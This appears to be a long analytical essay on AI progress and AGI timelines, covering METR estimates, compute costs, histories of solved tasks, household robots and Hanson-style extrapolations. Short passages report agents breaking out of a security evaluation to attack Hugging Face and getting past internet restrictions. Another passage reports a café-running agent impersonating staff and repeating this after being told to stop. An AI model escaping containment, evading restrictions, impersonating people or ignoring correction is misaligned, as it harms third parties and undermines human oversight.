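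The doubling is also uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when all developers' models were included. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the results from public models alone could reflect a single jump at Mythos followed by the old pace, and that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the change.

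Outsiders can't resolve this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to avoid helping others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell by how much. He added that METR had concluded AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. METR's judgement still deserves considerable weight, since its staff saw the data and took no payment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already passed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

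OpenAI's figures show much less acceleration. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI measures its own progress since August 2025 at 16.4 index points a year, only 17% faster than the 14 points Epoch AI estimates for the whole frontier since late 2024. OpenAI's specialists also credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, although one pretraining researcher said that an agent had suggested important ones. Epoch AI found that the earlier acceleration, which came with reasoning models, was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers in a way it can't check a choice of research direction.

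By Naam's rule of thumb, the 80% time horizon doubles with every five index points. Growth of 14 points a year then means a doubling every 4.3 months, and OpenAI's rate of 16.4 points means one every 3.7 months. If the whole frontier sped up to 28 points a year, the horizon would double about every two months. A horizon of 35 hours in November 2026 would then grow to a work month by spring 2027 and a work year by the end of 2027. The rule comes from much shorter tasks, and OpenAI's experience with real work suggests that it overestimates the horizon.

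### Chips, cost and the pauses of 2026

The trend could instead slow. The first reasoning models used little reinforcement learning compared with pretraining, so developers could increase it many times without much affecting the total budget. Once it makes up a large share of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. Some of the acceleration since 2024 may therefore be a one-time gain.

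Training budgets can't keep growing 3.5-fold a year for long either. At that rate, if a model cost $1 billion to train in 2026, its successors would cost $12 billion in 2028 and $150 billion in 2030. Wiblin estimates the whole industry's 2026 spending on data centres and equipment at about $600 billion. Revenue is growing fast enough to allow further large increases, but probably not a 150-fold increase in the cost of a single training run over four years.

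A shortage of chips has also limited growth in computing power. The price of a given amount of computing power used to fall by about 30% a year, but the rent for an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026, according to Wiblin. He attributes the rise to demand from agents and to slow growth, only 20% a year, in the number of machines that print advanced chips. Even so, the available computing power was still tripling annually. Bengio and colleagues add energy and training data to the possible bottlenecks, and consider a plateau, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration all plausible before 2030.

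Running agents is becoming expensive too. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October 2026, up 62% in a month. That would come to $600,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest tenth of users used at least $23,000 worth a day. OpenAI evidently considers this worthwhile for AI researchers, but few employers could spend as much on an ordinary office worker. The cost matters much less for the RAND definition of AGI than for high-level machine intelligence, which by definition has to be cheaper than human workers.

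Finally, AI companies could slow progress deliberately. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a security evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After another agent got past internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI stopped most remaining training and tool use for its most capable models, and it later shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

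On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

So far the pauses seem to have had little effect on capabilities. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, and METR found that Anthropic progressed fastest in the same months that its chief executive was asking for a slowdown. A complete stop by every leading developer would delay the extrapolated dates by about as long as it lasted, so a two-week pause hardly matters when the uncertainty is measured in years. A long, enforced pause would matter a great deal, but the recorded pauses in 2026 were all short and voluntary.

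### Dating a general system

GPT-2 (2019) was arguably the first demonstration of a general language system, since a single model attempted to summarize, translate and answer questions from written prompts alone. Routine use of such systems began less than four years later, with ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

AI has matched humans on one test at a time, in an unexpected order. General models reached gold-medal standard in Olympiad mathematics in 2025, six years after GPT-2. In November 2026, they still couldn't design an evaluation that METR's staff wanted to use. OpenAI's researchers also still considered themselves better than the models at choosing which ideas to pursue, though one doubted that they would stay better.

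## What the six histories have in common and where they differ

Machines reached human parity at recognising photographs five years after the first demonstration, but took 65 years to reach it at summarising text. The table gives the dates for all six histories and the method used at each stage. It has eight rows because chess, Go and image recognition need one each. Several dates are debatable, so most intervals could shift by a few years and some by a decade.

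| Task | First demonstration | Routine use | Human parity, and the test | Years to routine use | Years to parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, tree search with hand-written scoring | By 1997, same method | 1997, match with Kasparov; same method on special chips | 40 at most | 40 |
| Go | 1968, hand-written rules | By 2002, hand-written rules | 2016, match with Lee Sedol; neural networks with tree search | 34 at most | 48 |
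| Recognising photographs | 2010, features designed by people | Unclear | 2015, ImageNet error against one trained person; convolutional network | – | 5 |
| Summarising | 1958, word counts | 1990s, snippets in search results; by 2025, LLM summaries of whole documents | 2023, short news articles against freelancers; LLM | Over 30 | 65 (8) |
| Conversation | 1966, hand-written rules | 2022, LLM | 2025, five-minute typed test; LLM with persona prompt | 56 (7) | 59 (10) |
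| Images from text | 2001, library of 3D models | 2022, diffusion models | 2025, selected pictures against photographs; diffusion model | 21 (7) | 24 (10) |
| Driving | 1986, steering from camera images | 2020, mapped streets with remote helpers | By 2025, injury crashes per mile in mapped cities; same method | 34 | 39 |
| General language work | 2019, pretrained transformer | 2022, with training on human preferences | 2025, Mathematical Olympiad; with reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 3 | 6 |

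The figures in brackets count from the first neural network for the task, which came in 2015 for summarising, conversation and images alike.

### Three claims about the pattern

Conversation and summarising fit well with the common description of AI progress as slow for decades and then suddenly fast. Chess programs improved at a nearly steady rate. The best ones gained an average of about 43 rating points a year up to 2006, when they passed the best human rating, and about 47 a year from then until 2020. In driving, an early success came before a long period of slower progress. A van steered itself across most of America in 1995, but it took another 25 years of work before the public could ride without a driver.

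Even where the description fits, researchers used different methods in the slow decades than in the fast years. Between ELIZA and ChatGPT, they dropped hand-written rules and started again with networks that learned from text. So a field's slow progress is little help in predicting how soon it will speed up, because that depends on whether someone finds a better method.

The table gives only weak support to a second claim, that tasks begun later take less time. From summarising onwards, in order of starting date, the waits for parity are 65, 59, 48, 39, 24, 5 and 6 years. But a task begun in 2001 must have taken 25 years or less to have a parity date by 2026. Leaving out chess, the starting dates are spread over 61 years and the parity dates over only ten, from 2015 to 2025, so the tasks that started last would have the shortest waits anyway. Counting from the first neural networks, the waits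 are eight, ten and ten years, with no sign of shortening.

The histories do still support the claim that progress came on several tasks at around the same time, once a general method and enough computing power were available. In 2015 alone, neural networks passed the human score on ImageNet, beat a European Go champion, and made their first attempts at writing headlines, holding conversations and generating pictures from captions. Chatbots and image generators both reached the public in 2022.

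This is still much weaker evidence than seven independent cases would be. The tasks shared techniques, chips and often the same few companies, so they are closer to one case than to seven. Chess is a separate case, and driving is partly separate because Google's project began before the breakthrough in image recognition. Two or three independent cases can show that a general method can advance many tasks at once, but not how often such methods appear or whether the current one will be enough for the remaining tasks.

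### What the fast tasks had in common

After 2012, AI improved fastest on tasks that had most of these advantages: plentiful examples to learn from, answers a program could check, mistakes with minor consequences, and no need for a body. Chess took 40 years and Go took 48, even though both had all four. The advantages only help once there is a method that can use them and hardware to run it on.

The amount of training data varies enormously. A slide from a talk by Shafiullah, a robotics researcher, converts text into the hours a person would need to read it. By that measure, Meta's Llama 3 learned from 790 million hours of text and GPT-2 from 475,000. A large public collection of robot recordings held 4,000 hours, and a private one held 10,000.

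Robot makers are now trying to close this gap. Figure, a company in California, first tried to buy recordings of people doing physical tasks, but the sellers couldn't supply enough variety or quality, according to Figure's *Introducing Index*. It now collects video through a phone app and wearable cameras, adding about 35 minutes of video every second, according to Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. That is about 50,000 hours a day, or five times the private robot collection. Matching Llama 3's 790 million hours would still take 43 years at this rate. The comparison is only a rough guide, because an hour of video isn't equivalent to an hour of reading, and film of a person's hands doesn't include the motor commands a robot needs.

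Automatic checking may matter even more. Wiblin says that METR and many others have found the density of feedback to be the best single predictor of where AI improves fastest. He compares two tests of office work. On GDPval, OpenAI's collection of well-specified tasks from 44 occupations, models beat professionals about 40% of the time in September 2025. By July 2026, graders preferred the professional's answer less than 5% of the time. On AA-Briefcase, which simulates a month of work with thousands of disorganised files, the best model met every requirement of a task only about 3% of the time.

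AI programs graded the later GDPval answers, and human graders might have been less generous. We also can't tell from the 3% how often a competent person would meet every requirement. But the experiments with real businesses support the same conclusion. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put one in charge of a café in Stockholm and another in charge of a shop in San Francisco. The café's agent hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. New cafés often lose money under human managers too, so the losses are weaker evidence of the agent's limits than the egg order is.

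In a simulated vending-machine business, the amount models finished with rose from about $1,000 to about $10,000 within a year. The test's designers think a good human player could make over $60,000. Models are clearly getting better at messy work, but Wiblin points out that nobody has a common scale for clean and messy tasks, so we can't tell whether the gap in performance between the two is growing or shrinking.

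We also can't say which of the four advantages matters most, because they tend to be present or absent together. A robot, for example, lacks all four, since it has little data, gets slow feedback, can break things and has a body.

### The tasks that have no history yet

Every row of the table ends in human parity on some test, because people write histories of solved problems. This makes AI progress look faster and more reliable than it has been. Suppose researchers had begun ten tasks in 1966 and finished four of them by 2026, after 30, 40, 50 and 60 years. The finished tasks took 45 years on average, but the typical task has taken more than 60, and some may never be finished. The choice of test adds to the bias. The table counts summarising as solved because the test used short news articles, but AI had still not reached parity on harder documents by 2026, 68 years after the 1958 starting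 point.

Critics can be selective in the opposite way, by collecting whatever machines still get wrong. The best protection against both kinds of selection is to examine tasks that people have long wanted machines to do.

Housework is an obvious one. In September 2026 Figure tested its humanoid in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where it had collected no data. The robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, fold towels or make a bed, with up to a minute for each toy and three for each towel. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) reports that an attempt counted as a failure if the job was only partly finished or a person stepped in for safety. The robot completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. An otherwise identical system that hadn't been pretrained on Figure's video collection completed about 9%.

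This was a demanding test for a robot demonstration, but Figure reported the numbers itself, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that they haven't had independent peer review. The surroundings and objects were new to the robots, but Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* explains that they had practised the same three chores elsewhere. If each chore has an independent 56% chance of success, the robot would finish all three on 18% of days.

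People in San Francisco can already hire a humanoid cleaner from the start-up Tau Robotics, but a human operator pilots it remotely. One of Tau's founders says the robot can vacuum and mop by itself. It needs the operator to load a dishwasher, make a bed or clean a toilet, according to Newsit's *Ρομπότ στο Σαν Φρανσίσκο κάνει σκούπισμα, σφουγγάρισμα και το σπίτι «λαμπίκο»*. When a reporter booked a visit, the robot struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. A second visit went better, although the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over, as Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) recounts. Waymo's remote staff advise a car that drives itself, whereas Tau's operators do much of the robot's work.

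*π0.5* (2025), a paper from the robot AI company Physical Intelligence, argues that the hard part for robots is doing even a simple task correctly in a new place or with new objects. Strength and speed aren't the main obstacle. At a Beijing competition in August 2026, robots sprinted at superhuman speeds while others in the same hall made beds and tidied rooms, according to The Business Times' *My ultimate dream is a bit like The Matrix*.

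General language models may help with this. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) connected GPT-6 Astra to a humanoid with a library of ready-made skills, such as walking to a place, picking something up and opening a drawer. The robot cleared up a kitchen it had never seen. This first demonstration of the combination is promising but, as with driverless cars, it is little evidence of reliability. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* points out that doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years. By late 2026, household robots had first been demonstrated but were some way from working routinely without help, let alone matching a human cleaner.

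There is much less evidence on learning on the job. After a year in a job, a person knows which supplier is always late and which rules nobody follows. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it has to rely on notes or stored records that it reads back when needed. Notes work well for facts and probably less well for skills. As of July 2026, Wiblin knew of no real progress on continual learning.

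In one small example, the Stockholm café's agent impersonated an Andon Labs employee in an application for an alcohol licence. When the company told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. The agent may have remembered the correction and ignored it, or followed it too literally, but a human manager would soon be fired for doing the same.

### Moravec's paradox

Machines could win a mathematics medal before they could reliably make a bed, which is an example of Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution, which has had hundreds of millions of years to improve animals' senses and movement but very little time to improve abstract reasoning.

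Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, adds that a skill must also have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction, since age alone isn't enough. He also argues that evolution can't have written the skills directly into our genes, because describing the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections would take about 100 terabytes and the human genome holds less than a gigabyte. Evolution must therefore have improved the brain's design and its way of learning, and each person learns the rest.

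Erdil estimates that a brain performs between 10^14 and 10^16 operations a second, or between 10^23 and 10^25 by the age of 30. Grok 4's training used at least 50 times as many. If that estimate is roughly right, a shortage of computing power can't explain why robots are clumsy, and the brain must be better at learning physical skills from limited experience.

Moravec's paradox surprises us because we judge difficulty by comparing people. Almost everyone can fold a towel and hardly anyone can play chess like Kasparov, so chess looks harder. Erdil thinks that when people differ widely in a skill, evolution often hasn't optimised it much, so it should be easier to automate. In December 2024 he expected software engineering and the abstract parts of research to be automated before the work of plumbers, mechanics and surgeons. His prediction looks right so far, though programming was already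 one of AI's strengths when he made it.

Image recognition fits the evolutionary explanation poorly. Vision is far older than language, yet machines matched a person on ImageNet ten years before they could keep up a five-minute conversation. Part of the reason is that naming an object in a photograph is only a small part of seeing. The rest is probably data, which Erdil also includes in his account. A machine with worse learning methods can compensate by training on far more examples than a person ever sees.

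That matters for robots, because developers can collect more data much faster than they can match hundreds of millions of years of evolution. The jump from 9% to 56% in Figure's trial suggests that lack of data was a large part of the problem. If robots keep improving as the video collection grows, the difficulty Moravec's paradox describes will turn out to be temporary. If they level off well below the reliability a household needs, the brain's advantage in learning will look much more important.

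### The argument about moved goalposts

AI researchers have long complained that people stop saying a task requires intelligence as soon as a machine can do it. People once thought chess required intelligence, but after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 they called it "just search". If every success is discounted this way, no achievement can count as progress towards AGI.

*The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 blog essay from Second Thoughts, gives the usual reply that people expected chess to require general intelligence because the only chess players they knew were people, who have it. Chess, like Go, was a poor test of general intelligence, and researchers could find that out only by passing the test.

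This reply is mostly right, and it applies to exams too. A bar exam doesn't check whether candidates can remember what a client told them last week, because any person who can pass it can also do that. But a machine can have one ability without the others that usually accompany it in people, so an exam designed for people leaves out much of what an employer needs to know about a machine.

But demanding a new test is fair only if the critic can name the ability that the old one failed to measure and describe a result that would demonstrate it. Second Thoughts did name some missing abilities. It said language models were succeeding at tasks that need no background and can be done in a few minutes without revising or backtracking. By 2026, agents were completing programming tasks that take people many hours and correcting their own mistakes, so that part of the objection mostly no longer holds.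 The essay's doubts about long-term memory have held up better.

People who complain about moving goalposts also have a point about forecasts. Sceptics repeatedly said that a task would need something close to general intelligence, and then a narrower method did it. Anyone who says the same about a task that is still unsolved should be less confident because of this record. Second Thoughts draws this lesson too, and warns that particular tasks may be solved unexpectedly quickly even if AGI is decades away.

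### From a list of tasks to a general system

The table's parity results come from many different systems, and nobody has built a single machine that achieves them all. This objection to the table is weaker now that one large language model can do several of the tasks, but it still applies.

Jobs also include work that lists of tasks leave out. Someone has to notice that something needs doing, decide whether it matters more than other work, find out who knows the answer and remember what went wrong last time. Second Thoughts observes that benchmark tasks are ones you could give to new employees in their first five minutes. That makes them easy to score, but firms usually pay long-term employees for work they couldn't have done when they started.

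A more convincing demonstration would test a single system on tasks sampled from people's actual work, rather than chosen by its developers. It would run for months, so that learning on the job could matter, and compare the system with people experienced in that work. The results would have to include serious mistakes, human help and cost. Wiblin suggests a simple version. He would take it as a major sign of approaching AGI if Andon Labs' shops began to make a profit in competition with human managers.

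How much the open tasks matter depends on the definition. A system that can't clean a house could still be AGI under the RAND definition, which allows exceptions, but it could not be high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task.

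## Estimating the years left from the years already spent

If we knew how far AI has come toward AGI and how long that took, we could work out how long the rest will take at the same speed. Several people have tried this, and their answers range from about three years to several centuries. Others doubt that anyone can judge the distance, so they use only the number of years that researchers have tried to build it without success.

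### Hanson's survey

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a simple version of this estimate in *AI Progress Estimate* (2012). He had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993 and had just gone back to a conference on probability methods in AI. The demonstration that impressed him most was a program that described short videos in sentences. Judges rated 27% of its sentences as true and 8% as describing something important in the video. Hanson guessed that his old area had covered 5–10% of the distance to human ability in 20 years, without noticeable acceleration.

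If a field covers a share *f* of the distance in *t* years and keeps the same speed, the time left is

$$t\,\frac{1-f}{f}$$

If the first 20 years of work (*t* = 20) covered 5% of the way to AGI, 380 years remain at the same pace. If they covered 10%, 180 years remain. An expert who is unsure which share is right is therefore unsure of the time left by 200 years.

Until 2017, Hanson asked experts he met at conferences and workshops the same question. He asked about each field as people had defined it 20 years earlier, because almost any field looks successful if its members redefine it around whatever worked. The table is based on AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) and adds the formula's result.

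| Year | Expert | Field | Share covered in 20 years | Years left | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Hanson and a few colleagues | Probability methods | 5–10% | 180–380 | Steady |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 | Steady |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 | Steady |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Over 1,980 | – |
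| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Language | 20% | 80 | – |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | 0 | – |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Over 1,980 | Faster |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | 380 | Slower |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | 180 | Slower |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | 380 | – |
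| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | 380 | Faster |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | 180 | Faster |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | 380 | Faster |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 | – |

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* puts the median of this sample at 372 years from 2020. Mitchell's answer alone gives the same figure, since it implies 380 years from 2012 and eight of those had passed by 2020.

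To get one date from many fields, AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median field reaches human level. If a general system instead needs every field to reach human level, the slowest field sets the date, which is about 4,000 years away based on Husfeldt's answer. If human-level language were enough, the date would be 2093 based on Cardie's answer.

Two of the experts also contradict each other on constraint problems, which ask for a solution that meets a list of conditions, such as a school timetable in which no teacher is in two rooms at once. Faltings thought programs had passed people at this 20 years earlier, and Kautz agreed. Rossi, whose field sounds nearly the same, thought programs had come 10% of the way to human level. They probably had different tasks in mind, and the question left each expert to decide what "human level" meant.

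The survey's own answers already cast doubt on the assumption of constant speed. The experts who answered "steady" all did so in 2012, the year of AlexNet, while the four who reported acceleration all answered in 2014 or later.

### The same sum on a larger survey

AI Impacts asked a similar question in its 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. Respondents named their subfield, said how many years they had worked in it, and estimated how much of the distance to human level it had covered in that time. In this version, *t* therefore differs from person to person.

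| Group | Responses | Median years left, from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's sample | About 15 | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, all | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| At least 20 years in the field | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 | 2044 |

Hanson suggested that his figure was longer because he had asked only people with 20 years' experience. Experience does explain a lot of the gap, though it isn't obvious why. If a field moves at a constant speed and everyone judges its progress correctly, newcomers and veterans should estimate the same date.

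Researchers who entered a field at different times will get different dates from this method if progress has sped up. Suppose a field has covered 10% of the distance in 20 years, with 7 of those 10 percentage points coming in the last five. A researcher who has been there for all 20 years would estimate another 180 years for the remaining 90%, while one who arrived five years ago would estimate about 64, though both have measured past progress correctly. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field.

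AI Impacts also considers another explanation, that newcomers overrate the progress made since they arrived. The formula gives 28 more years for a researcher with five years' experience who reports 15%, and 113 for one with 20 years' experience who reports the same share. If people tend to name a similar share regardless of experience, the formula will give newcomers shorter timelines even if the field has progressed at a constant rate. We can't tell from the survey how much of the gap comes from each cause.

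The estimates still differ after accounting for respondents' experience, at 142 years in the 2016 survey and 372 years in Hanson's. Hanson's sample included fields, such as analogical reasoning, that nobody named in 2016, and the 142-year estimate comes from eight people, so the remaining difference may not need much more explanation.

Other signs also suggest that respondents didn't think very hard about their percentages. Answers about machine learning as a whole implied 32 years, while answers about a narrow subfield implied 44, even though the whole field can hardly reach human level before its parts. The median of 36 years does match the median from the same survey when it asked directly for a date, but other wordings of the direct question gave less consistent answers.

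### What 372 more years of the same would mean

In 2021 Mark Xu, drawing on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, argued that the 372-year estimate refutes itself. The experts' 5–10% came in 20 years during which the computing power available to AI researchers grew about a thousandfold. "The same speed" therefore means another thousandfold increase every 20 years, and 372 years contain 18.6 such periods:

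$$1000^{18.6}\approx10^{56}$$

Xu and Shulman also did a more careful version. The price of a calculation had been falling tenfold every 7.7 years, which makes it 10^48 times cheaper after 372 years. If the world economy grew by 3.5% a year, people could also spend about 10^5 times as much. GPT-3 took roughly 10^23 operations to train, so the largest training run of 2392 would take

$$10^{23}\times10^{48}\times10^{5}=10^{76}\text{ operations}$$

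Physics rules out 10^76 operations, at least on Earth. Erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy, and at room temperature all the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth could power only about 10^55 erasures. It is also vastly more than any plausible amount of computation in the evolution of the human brain. Evolution produced intelligence without a designer, so Xu and Shulman conclude that AGI must need far less than 10^76 operations, and that something is wrong with the straight line. The 142-year estimate implies about 10^43 operations, which they find more arguable but still extremely high.

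A savings account illustrates the mistake. Someone deposits $1 at 10% annual interest and wants $10 billion. After 217 years the account holds $1 billion, which is 10% of the target. Hanson's formula predicts about 1,950 more years, but the saver needs only 24.

The formula does work if the saver counts zeros instead of dollars. At $10 the account has one of the ten zeros it needs, so it is 10% of the way there after 24 years, and multiplying 24 by ten gives almost exactly the right total. Whether the formula works for an expert's "5%" depends on whether that figure is more like a count of dollars or a count of zeros.

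Xu and Shulman think progress toward human-level AI is closer to progress measured in dollars, with most of it appearing to come at the end. A human brain is less than ten times the size of a chimpanzee's, and chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of evolutionary history. Yet hardly anyone would say that an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities was 90% of the way to human level.

The survey doesn't fit this reading well. If the experts were counting something like dollars, a thousandfold growth in computing power should have looked like rapid acceleration, but the people Hanson asked in 2012 hadn't noticed any. Xu and Shulman have to assume that the acceleration was still to come. The later answers, and the 67% in the 2016 survey, suggest that it had started.

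Hanson's defenders could reply that the limit was always ideas, not computing power. If nobody would know how to build AGI even with an infinitely fast computer, then the speed of a computer in 2392 doesn't matter. This objection is serious, but it conflicts with Hanson's own suggestion that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, most of which are hard to explore until hardware improves. The history of Go fits that suggestion, since researchers had tried both self-play and neural networks by 1999.

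The short estimates from 2016 have the opposite problem. Many of those respondents had watched the computing power behind the largest models grow about tenfold a year, which nobody can sustain for 30 years. If computing power drives progress, progress should slow when growth in computing power slows. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates how this would affect the length of task that AI can complete, using OpenAI's spending since 2018 and its forecasts to 2030. With the expected slowdown, the paper projects that AI will complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. These dates are mainly an illustration. The paper finds longer delays for longer tasks and for higher reliability.

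### Hanson's sample in 2026

Some of these answers can now be checked. Cardie's estimate of 20% in 20 years is one percentage point a year. At that rate, AI would be about a third of the way to human-level language ability by 2026. Models have since matched freelancers at summarising short news stories and people at five-minute conversations. They still do worse than people at summarising difficult documents, but "a third of the way" is now too low to be believable.

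Mitchell's 5% implies that analogical reasoning should be at about 8.5%. The closest thing to a test of this is the ARC-AGI series, whose tasks have hidden rules. The consultancy Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 and wrote its own software libraries during unfamiliar games. Analogy involves more than solving puzzles, and Mitchell might reasonably say that her field was about something deeper, but 8.5% still looks much too low.

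Dollar's answer for grasping implies that robots would be less than 2% of the way to matching a human hand by 2026. Figure's humanoid completed 56% of its attempts at three household chores in unfamiliar homes. That doesn't mean it is 56% of the way there, but the result is hard to reconcile with less than 2%. Dollar's answer also noted that progress was accelerating, but the formula doesn't account for this.

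Progress in other fields is harder to score. Knowledge representation in the 1990s was largely about building stores of facts by hand. Language models answer questions about the world without those stores, so researchers bypassed the problem without solving it. Meese studies how human vision works. Microsoft's program passed the human score on ImageNet five months after he answered, but that is little evidence of progress in his subject.

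The answers were much more accurate about the ranking of the fields than about the dates. Apart from constraint satisfaction, language got the highest share, and it is the field where machines have since come closest to people. Grasping was near the bottom, and robots still can't do laundry reliably.

One reason the estimated dates were wrong is that training runs grew faster after 2012 than before. The largest training run grew more than a thousandfold between GPT-3 in 2020 and Grok 4 in 2025. At the pre-2012 rate, that growth would have taken about 20 years.

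### A score for AGI

A percentage would mean more if everyone agreed on what 100% was. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to settle this in *A Definition of AGI*, which defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as an educated person's. This definition is less demanding than high-level machine intelligence because it leaves out physical work and cost.

The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which mental test scores tend to rise and fall together. Each of the ten abilities counts for ten points, and the tests are adapted from ones that psychologists give to people. The last column shows the result of applying Hanson's formula to each ability separately, counting from GPT-5's release.

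| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Years left at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 2.4 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 | 1.0 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 7.2 |
| Long-term memory: storing | 0 | 0 | Never |
| Long-term memory: retrieving | 4 | 4 | Never |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 | 1.6 |
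| Speed | 3 | 3 | Never |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **3.4** |

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, about 2.4 years after GPT-4. The total rose by 30 points in that time, or 12.5 a year. At that rate, the remaining 43 points would take another 3.4 years, until January 2029.

Although the total rose, three of the ten abilities didn't improve at all, and they account for 23 of the 43 missing points. The other seven can add only 20 more. If each kept improving at its own pace, the score would stop rising at 77 towards the end of 2032, when working memory gained its last points. A date of 2029 depends on progress in mathematics or speech carrying over to the abilities that haven't improved.

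Storing new memories is the hardest case. The tests check, for example, whether the model remembers what it discussed with someone yesterday, or can follow a procedure it learned earlier in the week. Both models scored zero, so a line through their scores never reaches ten and can't be used to predict when a breakthrough might come. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing all ten scores instead of only the total.

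The zero also depends on what counts as memory. Developers can give a model a store of past conversations to search. *Cognis* (2026) tested one such system with eight models on questions about long chat histories, and the models got between 83% and 92% right. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 85%, only seven points less than Claude Opus 4.6, which suggests that much of the performance comes from the add-on. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", a strength that covers for a missing ability, because looking up a fact isn't the same as learning from experience. A more lenient judge could give the same models a memory score of eight or nine instead of zero.

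The estimate also depends on which abilities the score includes and how it weights them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the score for taking its list from an existing theory, since nobody can then drop an ability because machines are bad at it. But the theory doesn't specify how to adapt the tests for machines or how much each ability should count. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that one standard version of the theory lists 16 abilities, including smell, touch and several kinds of movement. Adding the five physical abilities, with zeros for both models, would turn GPT-5's 57 out of 100 into 57 out of 150. The straight line would then reach full marks in early 2033.

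*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up the scores, because strong abilities hide weak ones, and proposes a measure that penalises imbalance. One simple way to do that is to multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root, so that a single zero makes the result zero. Both models then score zero, which leaves no upward trend to extrapolate to AGI.

Two points are very few for a trend, and a third would help a lot. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model*, from November, still used those models' original scores. Newer models would certainly do better on some of the ten abilities, but we need to know whether they do better on memory.

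In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) make a better forecast from the same scores because they ask what kind of advance each gap needs. Adam Khoja also co-authored the definition. On one test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 44%, GPT-5 scored 71%, and people average 89%, so ordinary engineering may well close the remaining gap. On a test of judging whether events in a video are physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close this gap too, though they have much less evidence for this.

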